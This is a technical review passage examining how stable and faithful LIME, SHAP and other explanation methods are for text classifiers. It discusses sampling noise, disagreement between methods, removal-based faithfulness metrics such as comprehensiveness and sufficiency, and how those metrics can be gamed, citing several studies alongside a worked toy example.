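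These averages include runs with as few as 1,000 samples, so they probably overstate the noise at the default setting. In a later experiment in the same paper, Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unchanged film reviews with 4,500 samples, and about 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five. On average, then, a rerun replaced almost one of the five words. They used ELI5's version of LIME, so the original software may give somewhat different figures. They don't settle what causes the instability, but the random choice of which words to delete is the obvious candidate.

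Mardaoui and Garreau found close agreement between runs with 5,000 samples, but they used much shorter reviews and compared coefficients instead of rankings. Coefficients can be accurate while their order still varies by chance. In "not bad film", with an infinite bandwidth, the coefficient of "not" has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 samples and 0.006 with 5,000. But "bad" and "film" both approach −0.133, so either may rank higher, however many samples we draw. Long reviews contain many words with nearly equal coefficients, so the words that make the top five can change between runs.

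KernelSHAP has the same problem. Yang and colleagues explained one Yelp review twice with different random seeds and got visibly different heat-maps. They report that the problem gets worse as texts get longer. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) gives an example from a table of dry bean measurements, where three runs with identical settings each picked a different set of four relevant features. The paper attributes the variation to the choice of masks. KernelSHAP includes every mask of a given size if its budget allows, and draws the rest at random. A text of 30 words has 60 masks that keep or hide exactly one word, but 870 that keep or hide exactly two. With a budget of 500 masks, KernelSHAP therefore includes all 60 of the first group and samples the rest at random.

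### What the steadier versions fix

We can reduce this noise by drawing more samples, or remove it by choosing the masks by a fixed rule. *Shaping Up SHAP* proposes a version of KernelSHAP that selects masks layer by layer, where a layer is all masks of a given size. SHAP's default method for text, PartitionExplainer, follows a fixed tree and draws no random masks, so it should give the same attributions every time if the classifier is deterministic.

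Repeatable attributions can still be wrong. For example, a method that always highlighted the first word of the text would be perfectly stable. PartitionExplainer can give one of three interchangeable cue words twice the credit of the others on every run. Yang and colleagues report that their amortised model is stable across random seeds, but it only roughly reproduces their reference attributions.

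*Reliable Post Hoc Explanations* (Slack et al., 2021) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that keep the random sampling but report an interval around each attribution. The intervals help a reader see whether the difference between the fifth- and sixth-ranked words is larger than the noise, and whether more samples are worth the computation.

The interval describes uncertainty about the number LIME is estimating, but doesn't show whether that number is sensible. In the toy example, an ordinary 95% interval for the coefficient of "film" with 5,000 samples would run from about −0.14 to −0.12, which excludes zero even though the classifier ignores the word. More samples would narrow the interval and make the mistake more convincing. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of bandwidth or removal rule, both of which can change the sign of an attribution.

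### Retraining the classifier

Developers retrain classifiers regularly, and two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same parameters. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tested whether the explanations stay the same between runs. The experimenters trained two classifiers for each combination of four transformers and four datasets (financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and short biographies). The two classifiers in each pair differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top of the pretrained transformer. They gave the same label to the vast majority of texts, and only the explanations for those texts were compared.

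They took the top quarter of tokens from each explanation and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either, as a percentage. Identical sets score 100 and random sets about 14. They also compared the first classifier with a copy that could no longer do the task because they had reset its added layers to random values.

| Method | Overlap with the retrained classifier | Overlap with the reset classifier |
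|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |

For KernelSHAP, an overlap of 65 means that the two explanations share roughly four fifths of their top words. KernelSHAP is also the only one of the four methods whose explanations clearly differ between a working classifier and a reset one. The other three, which compute attributions from the classifier's internal gradients, highlight much the same words in both. One odd exception is RoBERTa on whole film reviews, where KernelSHAP's overlap was 50 with the retrained classifier and 85 with the reset one.

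KernelSHAP's overlap must fall below 100 partly because of its own sampling noise. Comparing two runs on the same classifier would show how much of the gap is noise. But noise can't account for all of it, since Integrated Gradients draws no random samples and its overlap was even lower.

The paper concludes that the methods fail the test because two functionally equivalent classifiers should get the same explanation. This seems too harsh on KernelSHAP. The classifiers agree on the labels of complete texts, but KernelSHAP uses their scores on masked texts, which may differ a lot. Suppose retraining raises the toy classifier's scores for "bad" and "bad film" from 0.1 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. All eight texts keep their labels, but the Shapley value of "not" falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and that of "bad" rises from 0 to 0.1, and each set of values is correct for its own classifier.

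One cause the paper suggests is redundancy, since a classifier can rely on any of several favourable passages in a review. Another is the unpredictable response to masked texts that Feng and colleagues and Hase and colleagues described. If redundancy is the cause, the change in the explanation reflects a real difference in what the classifiers learned. Differences in how classifiers arbitrarily respond to fillers are also real, but hardly anyone would want to know about them.

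Someone who received an explanation before a model was updated can't assume that it still holds afterwards, even if the decision is the same. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the task, such as which words mark a favourable review, needs explanations from several training runs, because those from a single run may reflect its random starting values.

### Changing a few words

Burger and colleagues also tested whether LIME's explanations stay the same after changes in wording that should not matter. In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts "peptic ulcers". Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" does not change the label, but it moves "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

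That rewording came from a search for changes that would disturb the explanation. To see how typical its effect is, we need to compare it with random rewording and with the noise from rerunning LIME on the original text. The table shows the share of top words that remained among the top words, averaged over the three classifiers.

| Texts | Words compared | Same text, run again | Random rewording | Rewording chosen to disturb the explanation |
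|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Top 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | Top 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Short sentences | Top 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

For the two longer kinds of text, random rewording changed the top words hardly more than rerunning LIME on the unchanged text did. Most of the apparent sensitivity to wording is sampling noise. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using only 500 samples and so overestimating how much rewording matters. That study also replaced some of the most important words, which naturally changes the explanation.

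The short sentences were reworded more drastically, which may explain why they look more fragile. The experiment allowed at least three replacements per text, which is more than a quarter of the tokens in an 11-token sentence. Random rewording also made the sentences much less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from about 170 to more than 600.

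The chosen rewordings lowered the share by 10 to 16 percentage points compared with a rerun. This matters for content moderation, where the author of a post controls the wording. In another test, on 300 hateful posts from Twitter, only 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two, although the posts' meaning hardly changed on an automatic measure of similarity.

It is less clear that LIME is at fault. The experiment required the label to stay the same, but the classifier's score could change, and so could its scores for the masked versions. The classifier may well score "becomes worse" and "gets worse" differently, and then a faithful explanation should change too. To show that LIME is at fault, we would have to show that the classifier gives the masked versions of both texts similar scores and that the explanations still differ.

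### When the methods disagree

Most practitioners notice instability when they run two methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought scores from different methods are not comparable, so they look at which features rank highest, in what order and with which sign.

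Some disagreement would remain even if every calculation were exact, because LIME and SHAP measure different things about a word, and Shapley values also depend on the value function. Disagreement has other causes too, and the published measurements combine the effects of several.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree on a news classifier built on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. They applied six methods to 7,600 sentences and compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence length. Their "feature agreement" is the share of these words that two explanations have in common. "Rank agreement" counts only the shared words that are in the same position in both lists, and it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

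The reported disagreement in over 90% of the top features sounds worse than it is, because rank agreement counts only words in the same position. If two explanations list the same 11 words, but the second moves the top word to eleventh place and the others up by one, their rank agreement is zero. Random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. The rank correlations over all the words are more informative. They were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for LIME with the other methods, and between 0.2 and 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

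KernelSHAP's lower figures may be partly due to noise. Krishna and colleagues used 500 masks per text because more made little difference to the attributions. But in Yang and colleagues' tests on BERT, KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks still ranked words quite differently from a more reliable estimate. LIME and KernelSHAP can agree closely when there are few features to rank. On images, where the features were a few large segments, their rank correlation was 0.90.

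In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods on classifiers based on DistilBERT, a transformer, and on a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions. They explained 500 texts from each dataset and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two explanations put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Grad-SHAP, like Deep SHAP, is a fast approximation of SHAP that uses the network's internal computations.

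| Methods compared | DistilBERT, long reviews | DistilBERT, single sentences | BiLSTM, long reviews | BiLSTM, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Grad-SHAP | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| LIME and Deep SHAP | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The τ of 0.04 in the last row is the most troubling result. It means that the two explanations put only 52% of word pairs in the same order, although both methods are meant to approximate SHAP values. They can't both be accurate for the whole ranking, so at least part of the disagreement is error. LIME used only 1,000 samples, which is too few for long reviews according to Burger and colleagues' results, but it used the same number for the BiLSTM and agreed much better with the other methods there.

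More likely, the two classifiers differ because the transformer's scores are further from a simple sum of effects. If words did not interact, most of these methods would give similar answers. Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this explanation, since the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. Agreement also depends on the type of task. For the BiLSTM on pairs of sentences, the correlation between LIME and Grad-SHAP was only 0.20 to 0.32.

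Neely and colleagues warn against overinterpreting a low τ. For one sentence, the average correlation between the methods was 0.01, yet nearly all of them highlighted "technically". A τ over all the words gives as much weight to the order of two unimportant words as to the order of the two most important ones. Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is one ideal ranking, so they want researchers to stop judging a new explanation method by its agreement with older ones. They propose instead that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

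Practitioners have no better solution. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. People who preferred one explanation often cited the theory behind the method or its date of publication, or said that the result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. (The paper's figure of 86% for people without a principled approach refers to 12 of these 14.)

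Developers can make the methods agree, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explainers agree about it, with a setting that controls how much they disagree. If this works by weakening the interactions between features, the new classifier may really be easier to explain, but the explanations describe that classifier, not the original. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is sound. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can build a biased model for which both methods produce explanations that look harmless.

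### Preferences for certain words and positions

If a method tends to rank punctuation or the start of a text highly, it will disagree with other methods for reasons largely unrelated to the prediction. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases by training classifiers on random data. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label, so there was nothing to learn. Over thousands of texts, an unbiased method's top-ranked token should fall in each position equally often.

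They measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten training runs of each model. With BERT, LIME scored between 0.15 and 0.24 on the three artificial datasets, PartitionExplainer between 0.19 and 0.26, and plain gradients between 0.39 and 0.53. With ModernBERT, a more recent model, LIME scored lower, between 0.03 and 0.12, while PartitionExplainer still reached 0.26 on one dataset. Overall, position bias was weaker with ModernBERT than with BERT, but bias toward particular tokens was stronger.

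A classifier trained on random labels still computes some function of its input. If it reacts more strongly to the first token, an explanation that highlights this token is faithful. Methods differ on the same classifier, so the choice of method matters, but they could differ because they measure different things. For PartitionExplainer, one possible cause is its token tree, which can give interchangeable tokens unequal credit depending on their position.

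Kamp and colleagues suggest that a method is more likely to be unreliable if its explanations differ from those of other methods. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others in its choice of positions was also the furthest from an even spread. But these two measures are not independent, because if most methods are fairly close to an even spread, the method furthest from them will usually be furthest from an even spread too. An outlier is worth checking, but a majority vote among methods would be a poor way to decide which explanation is correct.

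They also trained classifiers on a real task, recognising whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all not, which appeared in all six orders. Without a position preference, the top-ranked word should come from the first, middle and last sentence equally often. Departures from this even split were mostly small. For BERT, the top-ranked word came from the last sentence slightly more often, particularly in texts without causal language. For ModernBERT on causal texts, LIME was almost perfectly even (0.01), while PartitionExplainer was less so (0.11). LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken" for BERT. Integrated Gradients also picked punctuation and articles for ModernBERT, which looks wrong to a reader but could be accurate if the classifier relies on them.

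### Correct numbers with unreadable labels

An explanation can also go wrong after the attributions are calculated. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The attributions were valid, but Matplotlib, the plotting library, printed the letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, it also failed to join letters that should be connected.

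Zia and Malik measured the damage by drawing 200 words per language as they would appear on a chart, then running a text-recognition program on them. The table shows the character error rate, which is the number of corrections needed divided by the length of the word, so 0 is perfect. The common workaround rearranges and joins the letters before passing them to Matplotlib.

| Language | Default, version 3.10.8 | Workaround, version 3.10.8 | Default, version 3.11.0 | Workaround, version 3.11.0 |
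|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Persian | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Hebrew | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Urdu | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixed the default charts. Their score of 0.34 is close to the best measurable result, because the recognition program made about as many errors on well-drawn Urdu. But the update broke the charts of everyone who had adopted the workaround, because the library now reverses letters that the workaround has already reversed, and it shows no error message. Zia and Malik's own software gives readable labels with both versions.

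Tests of stability or faithfulness would not detect this fault because they use the numbers, not the chart. Only someone who reads the language would notice it. Zia and Malik have not yet tested whether native readers understand the corrected charts, which still run from left to right.

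## Can faithfulness be measured by removing the highlighted words?

Suppose one explanation of "not bad film" highlights only "not", while another highlights "not" and "bad". The most common test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted words and measure how far the classifier's score falls, then keep only those words and measure how much of the score remains. Checking whether the explanations are stable or agree with other methods doesn't show which is more faithful.

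DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two metrics that most researchers now use for this. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked rationales, but these two metrics need no human marks. For a text x and a rationale r, they are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

where f is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the full text. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Since a low "sufficiency" means that the rationale is sufficient, "sufficiency loss" is a clearer name. The toy classifier gives these scores:

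| Rationale | Text left after removing it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | bad film | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| bad | not film | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| film | not bad | 0 | 0.3 |
| not bad | film | 0.3 | 0 |

"Not bad" should be the best rationale because it contains everything the classifier uses, and it has the lowest sufficiency loss. But "not" alone has much higher comprehensiveness. Removing "not" leaves "bad film", which is strong evidence for the opposite label, whereas removing both words leaves "film", which is no evidence for either. DeYoung and colleagues meant comprehensiveness to show whether a rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction. The formula measures how far the score falls when the rationale is removed, and the score can fall further if the rationale omits a word that, without its partner, counts against the label.

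Sufficiency loss has a similar fault. The classifier ignores "film", but that word gets a better result than "not" or "bad" because keeping only "film" leaves the classifier's score at a neutral 0.5.

These results come from the interaction between "not" and "bad". Every score in the toy table is sensible, so strange behaviour on incomplete texts can't explain them. If each word added a fixed amount to the score, a rationale with more of the supporting words would always have higher comprehensiveness.

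DeYoung and colleagues were cautious about their metrics. They said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to favour any one metric.

### From rationales to rankings

To apply these metrics to LIME or SHAP, a tester has to decide how many of the top words count as the rationale. Most testers average over several cut-offs. Hase and colleagues keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the results. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, remove the words one by one and average over every step:

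average comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top l words) ]

Here L is the number of words, and the sum runs from l = 0 to l = L. To compute average sufficiency loss, one starts from the empty text and adds the words back, most important first.

A deletion curve plots the score against the number of words removed. For the ranking "not, bad, film", the scores are 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the curve falls steeply and then rises. Some papers report the area under this curve, where lower is better. Others report the average fall, called the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC), where higher is better.

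"Not bad film" has six possible rankings:

| Ranking, most important first | Average comprehensiveness | Average sufficiency loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| not, film, bad | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.15 |
| bad, not, film | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | 0.275 | 0.425 | −0.15 |
| film, bad, not | 0.175 | 0.325 | −0.15 |

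The ranking with the highest comprehensiveness places "film" above "bad", even though the classifier ignores "film" and deleting "bad" would halve the score. Its comprehensiveness is high because removing "film" second leaves only "bad" in the text, which keeps the score at 0.1 for another step.

LIME at its default bandwidth gives the first ranking. SHAP gives the second if it explains logits. If it explains probabilities, "bad" and "film" are tied at zero, so the result depends on how the software breaks the tie. Averaging over cut-offs therefore doesn't remove the problem with "not" and "bad".

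### Different classifiers, different reactions to masks

Heavily masked texts are unlike the texts a classifier was trained on, so a faithfulness score partly depends on how that classifier reacts to them. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, examined how much this affects comparisons between classifiers. They ranked tokens with Integrated Gradients and replaced them one at a time, most important first, with an unknown-word token until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens replaced, and a text whose label never changes counts as zero.

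In one example, a classifier gives "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 71.7%. Replacing more words raises it again, to 94.8% when only "words" is left. The explanation gets the worst possible fidelity score, although it highlighted the words that mattered most.

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa on four tasks:

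| Texts | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT | Label never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.491 | 0.455 | 35% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.304 | 0.118 | 9% | 86% |
| News-site comments | 0.103 | 0.050 | 88% | 94% |
| Tweets about climate change | 0.678 | 0.722 | 5.5% | 14% |

The largest gap between BERT and RoBERTa is on the Wikipedia comments, which they label as toxic or non-toxic. BERT's label changed for 91% of the comments it was tested on and RoBERTa's for 14%, although the two classify the comments about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.903 and 0.907 (F1 measures accuracy in a way that allows for rare labels). About 91% of the comments are non-toxic, so these rates are roughly what we would expect if BERT labels a string of unknown-word tokens toxic and RoBERTa labels it non-toxic. If so, the fidelity scores for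 this dataset mostly show how each classifier labels meaningless text.

The average also doesn't show how many tokens had to be masked in the texts whose label did change. Crothers and colleagues take RoBERTa's 0.118 to mean that 88% of the tokens must be masked on average, but that figure counts every text whose label never changed as 100%. If both columns cover the same texts, masking about 16% of the tokens was enough for RoBERTa in the texts whose label changed, compared with about 67% for BERT.

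Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores are unsuitable for comparing the interpretability of two classifiers, but still consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of the same classifier. This is mostly right, because both explanations are then scored using the same classifier's responses to masked texts. But it doesn't guarantee that the better explanation will score higher. The six rankings in the toy example, for instance, all concern one classifier.

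Researchers still compare classifiers in this way. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal texts, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant alleges were violated. They also trained a version with an extra penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not make the predictions fairer, but it raised the sufficiency loss of SHAP's explanations:

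| Share of tokens kept | Ordinary classifier | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The loss rose in all five training runs, and El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the explanations became less faithful. But the ordinary classifier's loss is almost the same with about 5 of 512 tokens kept as with about 51. The loss therefore seems to depend mainly on how the classifier scores a document that is nearly all mask tokens, and the penalty may have changed that score. The explanations were also noisy, because KernelSHAP used only 128 masks for inputs of up to 512 tokens.

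Integrated Gradients showed an increase too, which El Kacemi and colleagues take as support. But if the classifier is reacting to the masks themselves, any explanation method would show an increase. Repeating the test with randomly chosen tokens would help separate the two possibilities. El Kacemi and colleagues leave tests without masking to future work.

### Should we simply search for the highest score?

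Removal metrics are closely related to the methods they evaluate. Zhou and Shah give two metrics on which no method can beat rating each word by how far the classifier's score falls when that word alone is deleted. The first metric checks whether removing the top-rated word changes the label. The second is the correlation between the attributions and those falls in score.

No standard method is certain to get the best average comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but a program can search for a ranking of the words that scores well on both. Zhou and Shah's program tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, then tries every remaining word in the next place, and repeats until it has ranked all the words. It can score a partial ranking because the metrics depend only on the order of the words and add up step by step. Trying every order would be impossible, since a sentence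 of 19 words, the average in their test, has about 10¹⁷ possible orders.

They tested the search on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with a RoBERTa classifier, removing words by deletion.

| Explanation | Average comprehensiveness | Average sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
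| Deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

If these metrics define a good explanation, there is little reason to use LIME or SHAP when a search scores better on them. Zhou and Shah accept this and recommend the search. They considered whether its rankings might only exploit the metric, and report that the rankings also did well on average on other removal metrics and were competitive on tests with known answers. They found no strong evidence that the search exploited quirks of the classifier.

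That is a reasonable defence of the search, but it doesn't show that the metrics are good measures of an explanation. Zhou and Shah themselves point out that, for any explanation method, we can invent a metric on which it scores best, such as similarity to that method's own output. They would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps people with a practical task.

LIME should do well on a removal test because it is fitted to texts with deleted words. This overlap between method and metric matters less if faithfulness means only that an explanation matches the classifier's behaviour when words are removed. It matters more if someone uses the test results to claim that LIME describes the classifier better than gradients do in general. Gradients estimate the effect of a very small change to a word's vector, so a test based on deletion puts them at a disadvantage.

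### Better scores without better explanations

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise it. A small change to the toy classifier shows how this could happen with removal metrics. If a developer lowers the score for the one-word text "film" from 0.5 to 0 and changes nothing else, the comprehensiveness of "not bad" rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the highest possible value for this review. Its sufficiency loss stays at zero, the full review still scores 0.8, and the explanation still highlights the same two words. Users would be unlikely to notice the difference, because hardly anyone writes a review consisting only of "film".

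Mask tokens would make this even easier, because a classifier could learn to react to the tokens themselves. A developer who trains several classifiers and keeps the one with the best faithfulness scores may unintentionally select one that reacts to masks in a way that raises its scores.

Researchers can also optimise the explanation method. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a transformer in two stages to produce attributions. They first train it to imitate explanations from existing methods, excluding near-duplicates and those that score poorly on any of ten removal metrics. They then shift the training towards making the sum of the attributions for a set of words correlate with the fall in the score when those words are removed. They evaluate the result with the same ten metrics.

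The DeepFaith paper presents a proof that an explanation with the highest correlation between summed attributions and score drops, for every collection of word sets, would also be best on six ranking metrics, including deletion and insertion. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists. In "not bad film", removing "not" lowers the score by 0.7, but removing both "not" and "bad" lowers it by only 0.3. DeepFaith's attributions lie between 0 and 1, so the sum for both words can never be smaller than the attribution of "not" alone. The best ranking for deletion also differs from the best ranking for insertion, so no single ranking can be best on both.

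### Retraining after removal

One way to avoid unfamiliar texts is to remove the highlighted words from the training texts as well, train a new classifier on what is left, and measure its accuracy. This procedure is called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). If the highlighted words carried information the classifier needed, accuracy should fall. Because the new classifier was trained on texts with gaps, the gaps themselves are less likely to have caused the fall.

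But when words are redundant, the drop in accuracy after retraining doesn't measure how much the original classifier depended on the removed words. Take two words that agree in 90% of texts, as in the earlier example, and suppose that each occurs in half of the texts and the correct label is positive exactly when word 1 is present. The original classifier uses only word 1 and is 100% accurate, and the explanations correctly highlight word 1. If we remove word 1 from every text and retrain, the new classifier learns to use word 2 and is still 90% accurate. Accuracy falls by only 10 percentage points, although the original classifier depended completely on word 1.

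Removing more of the words ranked by the original explanations may not help, because those explanations give word 2 no more credit than any other unused word. A recursive version of the test deals with this by explaining the new classifier after each round and removing the words highlighted in that explanation. In the example, the second round removes word 2, and accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

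The recursive test is more informative about the explanation method, but it examines explanations of a series of classifiers, and only the first is the classifier somebody wanted to explain. Retraining also measures average accuracy over a dataset, so we can't use it to check whether the explanation of a particular review is right, and every round adds more computation.

The gaps left by the removed words can also reveal the label. If a method tends to highlight early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones, the new classifier could learn to predict the label from the positions of the gaps. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the removed words were important.

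### Masks in training and softer removal

It takes less work to train one classifier on masked texts from the start, as Hase and colleagues propose, and use it for predictions, explanations and tests. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores then depend less on arbitrary effects of mask tokens, but an auditor who can't retrain the classifier can't use this method.

Training on masked texts also doesn't fix the problem with "not bad". The toy classifier already responds sensibly to incomplete texts, but comprehensiveness is still higher for "not" than for "not bad". Fixing this would require a different metric or an explanation that reports interactions between words.

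Another approach is to remove words partially instead of completely. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing explanation methods on text, uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency because earlier work found complete removal inaccurate. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. The soft metrics randomly delete some of those numbers, and the attributions determine how many. Important tokens lose more of their numbers in soft comprehensiveness and keep more in soft sufficiency.

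This test takes account of the size of the attributions as well as their order, and it doesn't have to remove any token completely. But ordinary training doesn't include partly erased lists of numbers either. Hase and colleagues found that replacing whole tokens with zeros disturbed BERT more than replacing them with mask tokens, so erasing numbers is not necessarily less disruptive. The test also needs access to the classifier's internal representations, which LIME and SHAP do not need.

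### Testing explanations with adversarial examples

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, score explanations using adversarial examples instead of removing words. An adversarial example is a slightly altered text that gets a different label. One attack replaces words with near-synonyms, another changes letters, and a third changes details such as names, places and numbers. They keep an altered text only if the classifier gives the new label a probability of at least 70%.

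They then explain both texts and compare the rankings of their words. Their distance is

d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is a rank correlation that can handle texts with different tokens. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Manna and Sett reason that the classifier must have processed the two texts differently to give them different labels, so faithful explanations should differ too. They call this a necessary test, not a sufficient one: a low distance counts against a method, but a high distance doesn't prove that it is faithful.

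The table shows the average distance under the synonym attack for explanations of a DistilBERT classifier:

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradients | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

LIME and SHAP score well, but a distance of 0.77 means a τ of −0.54, so the two rankings being compared are closer to opposite than to unrelated. The change of label may explain this. With two labels, a word that adds 0.2 to the probability of "positive" takes 0.2 from the probability of "negative". If the classifier treats every unchanged word exactly as before, and each explanation is about the label its text received, then changing the label flips the sign of these words' attributions and reverses their ranking. The distance for these words is then 1,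 even though their effects have not changed.

This would also explain why LIME and SHAP score lower on AG News, which has four labels, and why plain gradients score so low everywhere. Gradients often measure only the size of a word's effect, which has no sign to reverse. A random ranking would average about 0.5, which is higher than plain gradients score. Manna and Sett could make the test fairer by explaining the same label for both texts and checking whether the explanation shows what the changed words did.

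### How LIME and SHAP score in comparisons

Manna and Sett also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using the default settings of the ferret library, in which SHAP means PartitionExplainer.

| Classifier and texts | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, SHAP | Sufficiency loss, LIME | Sufficiency loss, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
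| BERT, film reviews | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| DistilBERT, news topics | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| BERT, news topics | 0.72 | 0.67 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT, tweets | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A negative sufficiency loss means the highlighted words alone scored higher than the full text. LIME has higher comprehensiveness than SHAP in five of the six rows, as it did in Zhou and Shah's test, but the differences are fairly small. Integrated Gradients did far worse on the film reviews in the same study, with comprehensiveness of 0.20 for DistilBERT and 0.19 for BERT.

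Comprehensiveness is highest on the tweets, where the classifiers had to recognise hate speech and were only 52% and 54% accurate. An explanation can be faithful to a bad classifier, so this result is another reason not to treat a high score as evidence that a classifier works well.

LIME looks much worse in the 2025 DeepFaith results. Guo and colleagues, who propose DeepFaith as a rival method, explained an LSTM and a transformer on IMDb film reviews and on AG News. They ranked nine methods on each of ten removal metrics and averaged the ranks, so a method that came first on every metric would score 1.

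| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Removing one token at a time | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

LIME and KernelSHAP each used ten samples per text, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. Ten masked versions can't separate the effects of the words in a film review, so these ranks are very weak evidence of how either method performs at normal settings. Removing one token at a time tied with DeepFaith on both AG News classifiers, although it requires no training and DeepFaith was trained with these metrics in mind.

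The average rank also hides large disagreements between metrics. For the transformer on IMDb, KernelSHAP had a middling average rank of 5.5. When Guo and colleagues removed its top words, it had the smallest average fall (0.283, compared with 0.759 for DeepFaith), but when they added those words to an empty input, it had the highest score of all nine methods (0.819, compared with 0.806).

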